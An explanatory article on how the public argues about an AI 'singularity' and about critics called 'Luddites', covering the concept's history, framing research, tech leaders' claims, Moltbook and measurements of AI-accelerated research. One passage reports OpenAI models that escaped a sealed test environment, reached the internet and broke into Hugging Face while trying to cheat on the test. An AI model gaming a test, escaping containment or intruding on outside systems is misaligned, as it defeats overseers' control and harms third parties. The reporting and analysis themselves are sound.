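# The singularity and the Luddites: how the public argues about rapid AI progress

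## What "singularity" and "Luddite" mean

In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), a singularity is the point when technological change, usually driven by machines more intelligent than people, becomes too fast or too strange to predict or control. "Luddite" is an insult for someone who seems to oppose technology out of fear or ignorance. Both words are older than the AI industry. "Singularity" entered discussions of technology through a mathematician's obituary in 1958, and the original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

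Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, have both said that the singularity has arrived or is arriving. In August 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that neither man had defined it. People who worry about AI, meanwhile, are called Luddites. David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, said on a podcast that the fear of AI destroying jobs is "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day", according to NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today*. Some critics have adopted the name. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who calls himself a Luddite, told NPR that real Luddites object to technology "being used to exploit people".

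### From an obituary to a date

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and computing, died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary for fellow mathematicians, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation of von Neumann's about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

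Ulam did not mention computers or intelligence in that sentence. Later writers have treated it as von Neumann's own statement, but it is a paraphrase from memory, and Ulam did not say which of the two men chose the word "singularity." Both would have known "essential singularity" as the mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that it has no limit there, not even an infinite one.

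The idea of machines that design better machines came separately, from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out what follows from this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are. If people designed that machine, it could design a better one. Its successor could do the same, and the sequence would continue as long as each machine did what it was capable of.

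Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the twentieth century. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that condition. Writers today often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI systems repeatedly helping to build more capable successors with little human guidance.

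Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. Chalmers credits him with introducing the term in a 1983 opinion article, but his talk ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did more to spread it. Vinge (1993) defined the event as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It would be caused by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and he listed four ways this could happen: a computer could "wake up", a large network could do so together with its users, people could become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain.

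He argued mainly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would leave people behind in the same way. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Ulam's sentence but remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

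The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership, and changed it again, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He described a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He argued that technology improves exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, and that this surprises people because they expect it to grow by a constant amount. His example was a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees no danger while they cover less than 1 per cent of the lake, but seven more doublings multiply them by 128 and cover all of it. Kurzweil estimated that the pace of fundamental technical change itself doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

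For Kurzweil, the curve ends in a merger of people with their machines. He put it in 2045, the year in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. He chose that year because he expected the computing hardware produced by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The choice is hard to justify even on his own terms. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a commentary on the book's forecasts, AI Impacts objects that nothing explains why the upheaval should wait for that threshold, when Kurzweil expected human-level machines by 2029 and dramatic changes in the early 2030s.

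### Three claims in one word

These writers differ so much that people have wondered whether they are writing about the same thing. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a briefing for policy makers from a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Amnon Eden argued that they are. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity happening by the middle of this century combines three claims.

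Acceleration is the claim that some quantity grows at an increasing rate. Writers disagree about which quantity to plot. Some have chosen computing power per dollar, others economic output or the spacing of milestones in evolution.

Discontinuity is the claim that this growth leads to a break in history, after which past experience is no guide. Eden compared this break to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing.

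Superintelligence is the claim that there will be artificial or enhanced human minds so much more intelligent than people today that measures such as IQ become meaningless.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, as the physicist Eric Chaisson does. He measures how much energy flows through a system per unit of mass, and finds that this figure rises faster and faster from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes, so he accepts acceleration. Eden reports that Chaisson also expects superintelligence, as the next evolutionary leap. But Chaisson sees no reason to think this leap more important than the earlier ones, so he rejects discontinuity.

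Eden's formula does not fit everyone. Ulam's sentence describes acceleration and discontinuity but, as Vinge noticed, not superintelligence. Kurzweil's discontinuity depends partly on the observer. He wrote that growth rates would remain finite, but that history would seem to rupture to people who had not enhanced themselves. He also thought one could say a good deal about life afterwards, whereas Vinge, asked what would happen a month or two after the event, said he had only analogies to offer.

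In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that mild versions of the singularity claims support one another but strong versions contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's Law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will do in 2099 assumes that progress will follow a smooth curve. That forecast is worthless if superhuman minds arrive before then and nobody less intelligent can foresee what they will do, and it is far too slow if those minds speed up research.

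Anyone judging an announcement that the singularity has begun needs to know which meaning is intended. Evidence that AI research is speeding up supports a claim of acceleration, but it leaves open whether a break in history is coming and cannot by itself establish that machines will far surpass people. Chalmers reserved the word for Good's intelligence explosion, which he distinguished from a loose sense (fast change with unpredictable results) and a strict one in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Altman and Musk did not publicly choose any of these meanings, so Marcus tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, Kurzweil's merger and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He judged that AI had met none of them.

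### Who the Luddites were

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in organised raids between 1811 and about 1817. The raids began in Nottinghamshire, where knitters attacked wide frames that made cheap, inferior goods. Raiders in Yorkshire attacked machines for finishing woollen cloth, and those in the north-west attacked steam-powered looms. Many raiders were skilled machine operators, and their quarrel with employers was largely about pay and working practices.

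They also wrote letters to employers, officials and newspapers, often in the name of Ned Ludd, whom they called Captain, General or King. Ludd was supposedly an apprentice near Leicester who smashed his master's knitting frames with a hammer in 1779. A Nottingham newspaper printed the story in December 1811, and historians have found no independent evidence that he existed. Kevin Binfield, who edited an anthology of the Luddites' writings, told NPR that the Luddites had no actual leader and that a mysterious one was more threatening.

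The government sent some 12,000 troops against them, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. That year a small group of Yorkshire Luddites ambushed and killed a mill owner, William Horsfall. Prosecutors charged more than sixty men at a mass trial in York in January 1813. Juries acquitted about half of them, and many of the accused had no connection with the movement. The authorities hanged some of the convicted men, including Horsfall's killers, and sent others to penal colonies. Machine-breaking flared up again in 1816, when raiders wrecked lace machines at Loughborough, and then died away.

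### A description and a verdict

When a speaker picks one of these words over a plainer one, communication researchers call it framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined this as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Many later researchers start from this definition. His example was the "cold war" frame in American news. Editors who used it presented foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and suggested American support for the other side.

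Entman illustrated the power of wording with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these people, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When other people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain one, under which 400 would die.

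A single term can also frame an issue. Entman took this point from the sociologist William Gamson, who gave the example of "affirmative action." Once such a label is widely accepted, a speaker who avoids it risks losing credibility or not being understood.

Friedberg's remark shows how "Luddite" does this. He predicts that AI will not destroy jobs, which can turn out true or false. By calling the opposite view "a Luddite idea," he also implies that the worriers are repeating an old mistake and should be ignored. A listener who thinks of the Luddites as people who misunderstood progress and lost will accept all this without hearing an argument for it. Merchant explained the insult's appeal by saying that "nobody wants to be associated with a loser."

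"Singularity" also implies a judgment, though a less obvious one, about how important the event is rather than whether it is good or bad. Eden complained that the word covers both a catastrophe in which machines threaten human existence and a triumph in which enhanced people escape disease and ageing. Kurzweil called his own version neither utopian nor dystopian. An event that ends human affairs as people know them makes ordinary policy questions seem minor, and people easily move from there to an inevitability claim, the idea that a technology will arrive and spread whatever anyone decides.

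Vinge wrote outright that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." His reason was competition, since a country that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He softened this a few pages later, writing that people still had the freedom to set the initial conditions. A speaker who just announces that the singularity is here makes no such allowance and does not have to defend the argument about competition.

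The two labels can apply to the same person. Eden noted in 2016 that an American think tank had called Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Both men had warned about superintelligent machines, so they were called Luddites for taking one of the singularity's central claims seriously. Musk has since become one of the most vocal people saying that the singularity has come.

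Such words may not change anybody's mind. Entman warned that a frame in a text does not necessarily influence its audience, because people notice and remember what fits the beliefs they already hold. The disease experiment is also an imperfect comparison. Its two versions described identical outcomes, so the wording alone must have changed the answers. But replacing "critic of AI" with "Luddite" also changes the speaker's claim, and a listener who reacts differently may be responding to the added claim.

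## How AI releases come to be read as signs of a singularity

Claims that the singularity has arrived tend to reach the public in stages. A company launches an AI product, or somebody posts a striking demonstration of one. Clips and screenshots spread on social media, usually with little explanation of how the demonstration worked. A well-known person interprets it, reporters write headlines about the interpretation, and critics dispute it. By then, many readers are judging that person's opinion without having seen the product or the full demonstration themselves.

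The stages do not always come in that order. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to cheat on the test. Days later, on 25 July, the podcast Relentless published an interview in which Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity".

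In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, for Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that it was easy to see why Altman might have a point, and cited the Hugging Face break-in. Zahn (2026) also put Altman's remark and the break-in side by side in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, for ABC News. In both stories the reporter connects the break-in to the singularity, and none of the remarks quoted from the interview mentions Hugging Face. Altman was recalling lunch-table conversations at OpenAI a decade earlier, when superintelligence had seemed a distant dream.

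The press interpreted Altman's remark in different ways. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026) gave one reading in its headline, but Zahn explained the singularity as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself. *Welcome to July 26, 2026* (2026), from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, connected the remark to a different event, the arrival of Claude Opus 5, a new model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which it called a "case in point." It listed the model's benchmark scores, then reported one dissenting claim that the improvement vanished on unfamiliar puzzle games.

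Critics disputed this reading within days. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had not set their own goals and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, objected to the story of an AI agent "going rogue" because it blames the technology and excuses OpenAI's engineering. They saw the episode as a gross failure of security. The same facts can support a story about a machine awakening or one about poor security, and people who call the episode a singularity have already chosen the first.

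### The leaders' statements, and what lay behind them

Altman had made a milder version of the claim a year before. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on 10 June 2025, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He cited several developments rather than a particular release: coding agents (programs that use a language model to carry out coding tasks), the insights that had led to OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3, and scientists who said they were two or three times more productive than before. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that it was not the same as a system updating its own code autonomously.

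Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that many people speculated about what new development had prompted Altman's essay, while others accused him of shameless hype. In *Sam Altman's a new blog post* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person asked whether the essay meant that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

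Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, found some evidence for Altman's claim. Weeks earlier, the Japanese company Sakana AI and the researcher Jeff Clune had published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent takes a coding test, reads its logs, and proposes and makes one change to its own code. The researchers then test the new version. They archive every working version, even those that score worse, so that later attempts can start from any of them. After 80 generations, the score on a common coding benchmark had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. This was software improving itself, although the agent changed the program around the language model and not the model itself. Altman had not cited this work in his essay, and Kahn found it only after Altman had made the claim.

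The essay also made later claims easier to support. Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", on a curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". Vinge and Kurzweil had written of a rupture, which should be hard to miss. As Quiroz-Gutierrez argued about Altman's version, if the change is gradual and daily life can look normal while it happens, any new ability may count as a sign of it. By the same reasoning, a disappointing release cannot count against a singularity that nobody expects to notice.

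Musk's statements began in early January 2026 in response to a competitor's tool. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, a Google engineer named Jaana Dogan posted that she had described a problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that it had generated in an hour what her team built the previous year. Millions of people saw the thread. The next day David Holz, who founded the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that he had done more personal coding over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Musk replied to Holz, "We have entered the singularity." He was interpreting another person's account of using the tool, and people who saw only his reply were even further removed from what Claude Code had done.

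Musk repeated the claim on Moonshots, a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The news agency LaPresse reported it on 7 January, along with the closing of a $20 billion funding round for Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk described the singularity as a point of no return, then discussed his plans for humanoid robots and brain implants. The funding gave him an obvious interest in such talk, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because his reply to Holz gave Anthropic free publicity.

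On 19 May 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, closed the company's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The line followed more than two hours of announcements, including the models Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni, new agents, a changed search box and smart glasses. Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that the line was deliberate: "We debated it back and forth". He said that he meant "the era that we're in" by the singularity, and he named agents, coding, science and mathematics as areas where AI was starting to work.

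He also explained why he had used the word. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he admitted that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and said he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency. He called the progress he was seeing "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers more productive. In a talk at Stanford in June, he said that ten years from now people would realise they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

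In late July, around the time of Altman's interview, Musk again wrote "We are in the Singularity", this time in response to a post about recent advances that included the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* gathered these statements into one story in August, after a reorganisation at Google in which Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind and the company's chief scientist left to found a startup. Axios treated the reorganisation as a sign too, calling it the clearest institutional evidence yet that the people building AI see something extraordinary approaching. The story also noted that people still chose the research goals and checked the results, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

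### Moltbook

Moltbook was a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. People could read it but were not supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that lets a language model manage a calendar, browse the web and send messages for its owner. The site opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours and that by 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and seemed to be inventing a private language.

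Screenshots of these posts spread quickly. On Friday 30 January Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, wrote on X "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah". The next day Musk wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in reply to Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, who had called the site one of the most incredible things resembling a science-fiction takeoff that he had seen. Karpathy had also said that he did not know whether a coordinated machine uprising was under way, but was sure that the site was "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare".

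Fortune put the singularity in its headline. Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, presented Musk's post as a warning, although the post's other sentence was about how little of the Sun's power people use. But Ma also reported Karpathy's caution and mentioned that people might have written some of the most sensational posts. Investors were less careful, and Li records that a joke cryptocurrency linked to the site rose 1,800 per cent.

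There were already reasons to doubt the claims about the site. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found its database unprotected and learned from the data that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran its supposed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

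Li then tried to measure how much of the activity came from people. An OpenClaw agent left alone wakes at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decides whether to post. If its owner tells it to post, that breaks the rhythm. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result under 0.5 indicates a steady schedule, and Li treated anything over 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

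Li then looked for the account that first raised each of six themes that had made the site famous. Three themes (consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion) began with accounts that posted irregularly. The site's instructions to agents had suggested a fourth, talk of "my human". Posts attacking humanity came first from an account that posted with middling regularity. They fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of all posts after the site shut down for about 44 hours and reopened on 3 February. The evidence on the sixth theme, a secret language, was mixed. Li could not trace any of the six to a clearly autonomous agent.

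Li's method has weaknesses. Its main check is the shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again by hand. Li argues that agents under human direction therefore came back first, and reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February, and attributes this to agents that needed no reconfiguring and returned before their owners. These explanations cannot both be right. Another early study, *Let There Be Claws* (2026), warned that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from the agents.

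Work that does not depend on the timing of posts supports the same conclusion. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments, and inspected the OpenClaw software to see what text each agent was given when it wrote. This text consisted of a file describing the agent's identity, its instructions, its stored notes and whatever the site was displaying, and they concluded that it largely shaped the output. Agents that seemed to be learning from one another were mostly responding to their current input. The researchers classed 47.9 per cent of the comments as having little substance, and found that the most active 1 per cent of agents accounted for 76 per cent of all activity. Posting peaked on 7 February and then fell sharply. Meta bought the site in March, according to *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the agents.

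Musk's remark was too vague to refute. Li accepts that something new did happen, because tens of thousands of agents were reading and answering one another, about a thousand times as many as the 25 agents in a well-known 2023 experiment. But most people reacted to the manifestos and the religion, the posts whose independence is most doubtful. The singularity interpretation also came well before the checking. Musk gave his within three days of the launch, and Li's paper is dated 12 February.

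### The Riemann hypothesis and ten days in November

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it, along with a broader version called the generalised Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof without an ordinary paper, as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

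This time the checking took a day. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof after running independent checkers, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported their "full confidence" in it. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of roughly 76,000 lines. By his own account, Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right comparison, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

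VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same days. Anthropic and OpenAI almost simultaneously released separate Lean proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant about which algebraic problems are hard to compute. The physicist Nathaniel Craig used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to take a step towards defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, which he called "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Another physicist used Astra to propose a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists are contesting the theory, but it still led to headlines about whether Astra had cracked the Theory of Everything.

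Within three days, news coverage shifted its focus from a researcher's claim to the AI itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) attributed the claim to a person. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) left the researcher, Alpöge, out of its headline, and its summary reported that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence.

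The people who drew the largest conclusions mostly used other images. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reaction of Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that methods good enough for this proof should work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. This is Good's feedback loop, but Yudkowsky presented it as a danger that might be close. He compared the situation to a company that had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which was not yet weapons-grade but came from a process that might get there.

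The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compared the proof to Move 37, which stunned professional Go players when AlphaGo played it in a 2016 match. He thought people would remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental work. Häggström had already called OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), he considered whether Alpöge's announcement deserved that description instead. Alpöge wrote of a "dawn across science".

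VentureBeat asked in a headline, "is The Singularity upon us?" Its reporter, Carl Franzen, wrote that we were not yet in a "post-human Singularity", because human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the first strategies and had to make sense of the results. He added that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", without saying which threshold. He also described techno-optimists declaring that the future had arrived early. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was more concerned that nobody yet understood the argument: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

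Forecasters had expected the proof to take much longer. A week earlier, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for a solution in 2035, and as recently as July it had been for the 2040s. After the proof, the odds on a prediction market that P versus NP, a central question about the limits of computation, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. Mowshowitz considered that jump an overreaction, though he also thought 5 per cent had been too low.

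Moltbook was a far weaker demonstration than the proof, yet one of the world's most famous businessmen used the word "singularity" about it almost at once. The proof was a checked result on a problem that people had named for decades as a test, and the prominent reactions to it were mostly about warnings, mathematics and understanding. Two cases cannot establish a rule, and mathematicians may just be more careful with words than technology investors. But anyone who used singularity announcements to measure the importance of AI events would have wrongly ranked Moltbook above the proof.

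### The forums

Much of the interpretation of a new AI release happens on forums before the press reports on it. The best-known forum on this subject is r/singularity, a section of Reddit that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes as a place to discuss AI, the future of humanity and speculative questions about technological transformation. Common labels in such circles include "decel", short for decelerationist, for someone who wants to slow AI down, and "doomer", for someone who expects it to end in catastrophe. Both are usually insults, used in the same way as "Luddite". The vocabulary has reached the business press, where Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted Altman's optimism with "the doomerism that has prevailed in recent years".

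Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, measured how hostile these communities are. They collected 931,640 posts made on 25 sections of Reddit between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, including 98,261 from r/singularity. They used a language model to label each post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, and to record whom or what the post attacked. On a sample that people had also labelled, the model caught 79 per cent of the posts people judged toxic, and people agreed with 73 per cent of its toxic labels.

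One study grouped r/singularity with three other large forums for broad discussion of AI and found that 4.4 per cent of posts in this group were toxic, compared with 30.0 per cent in 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or fighting over AI. In the general forums, 67.5 per cent of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2 per cent attacked people who oppose AI, and in the anti-AI communities, 46.5 per cent attacked people who support it.

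The 4.4 per cent figure is only a rough guide to r/singularity, because about a ninth of the posts used to calculate it came from there and more than half came from r/ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues left out comments, where most arguments on Reddit take place. They recorded the targets of abuse but not the words used, so their figures do not show how often people wrote "decel" or "doomer".

In March 2025 OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model, and users posted large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts in the hostile, polarised communities rose by 141 per cent, but the toxic share hardly changed, staying between 28.4 and 32.1 per cent from February to April.

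## The case that a singularity has begun

The most serious argument that a singularity has begun is that each improvement in AI now helps to produce the next. People at AI companies improve models by thinking of changes, writing code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and interpreting the results. AI systems now do part of this work, and better models do more of it. If they contribute enough, progress will keep speeding up until nobody can predict or control it.

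This argument requires much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, because a model can speed up research even if it is bad at many other things. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) points out that current models can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but cannot yet run a medium-sized internet business on their own. Linch infers that AI research must be more like mathematics, which has clear tests of success, than like entrepreneurship.

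Feedback of this kind is common. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and the result has been steady exponential growth. The argument therefore depends on how strong the feedback is.

### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple equation makes the question precise. Let C stand for the capability of the best AI system, and suppose that at any moment it improves at the rate

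dC/dt = k·Cᵖ

Here k sets the overall pace, and the power p determines how strongly current capability affects the rate of improvement. If p = 0, the system gains the same amount every month. If p = 1, the rate is proportional to capability, which gives exponential growth with a constant doubling time. If p is greater than 1, the rate grows faster than capability does, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

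With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until month 24, so an unlimited number fit into two years. Steady 12-month doublings would produce only a fourfold gain over the same period.

| Months from the start | Capability if every doubling takes 12 months (p = 1) | Capability if each doubling takes half as long (p = 2) |
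|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | no finite value |

On the second path, capability passes a thousand times its starting level about 17 hours before the limit. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, would have to slow the process before the limit. People who take this path seriously expect enormous growth before that happens. The two columns are identical at twelve months, though, so someone who measured capability only at the start and after one year could not tell which path the system was on.

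The limit can be many years away even when p is above 1. If p = 1.1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, and the limit is almost 15 years away.

Two opposing effects determine p. Better models add research effort, which shortens the next doubling. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so the next doubling requires more work. Suppose each doubling of capability quadruples research effort, while the next doubling needs twice as much work. The next doubling then takes half as long, which is the p = 2 case. If research effort only doubles, the effects cancel and the doubling time stays constant. If effort doubles while the work required quadruples, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress could slow down even as AI did more of the research every year.

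### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about the strength of the feedback comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

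Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 the best score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

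It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. The guess is hard for outsiders to check. METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had "multiple plausible interpretations".

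Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if overall progress has doubled in speed, the researchers' own work must have sped up much more. She reasons that models improve through more computing power and through better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Only the methods have sped up. If the two used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

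Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to finding better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter about equally, using a standard economic formula in which output rises with the square root of each. Tripling output with the same chips then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. She adds an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times as much labour, as if every researcher did ten days' work each day.

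Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. This agrees with Cotra's estimate but supports it only weakly, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and her answer depends heavily on the formula she assumes. If chips for experiments mattered less than she supposes, a smaller increase in labour would produce the same acceleration.

Cotra also compared METR's result with Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. She thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and the overall rate of progress rather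 than on what it had observed in current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

The finding surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. The AI Futures Project had published a well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI automates AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

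### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI has tested its agents on tasks closer to daily work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

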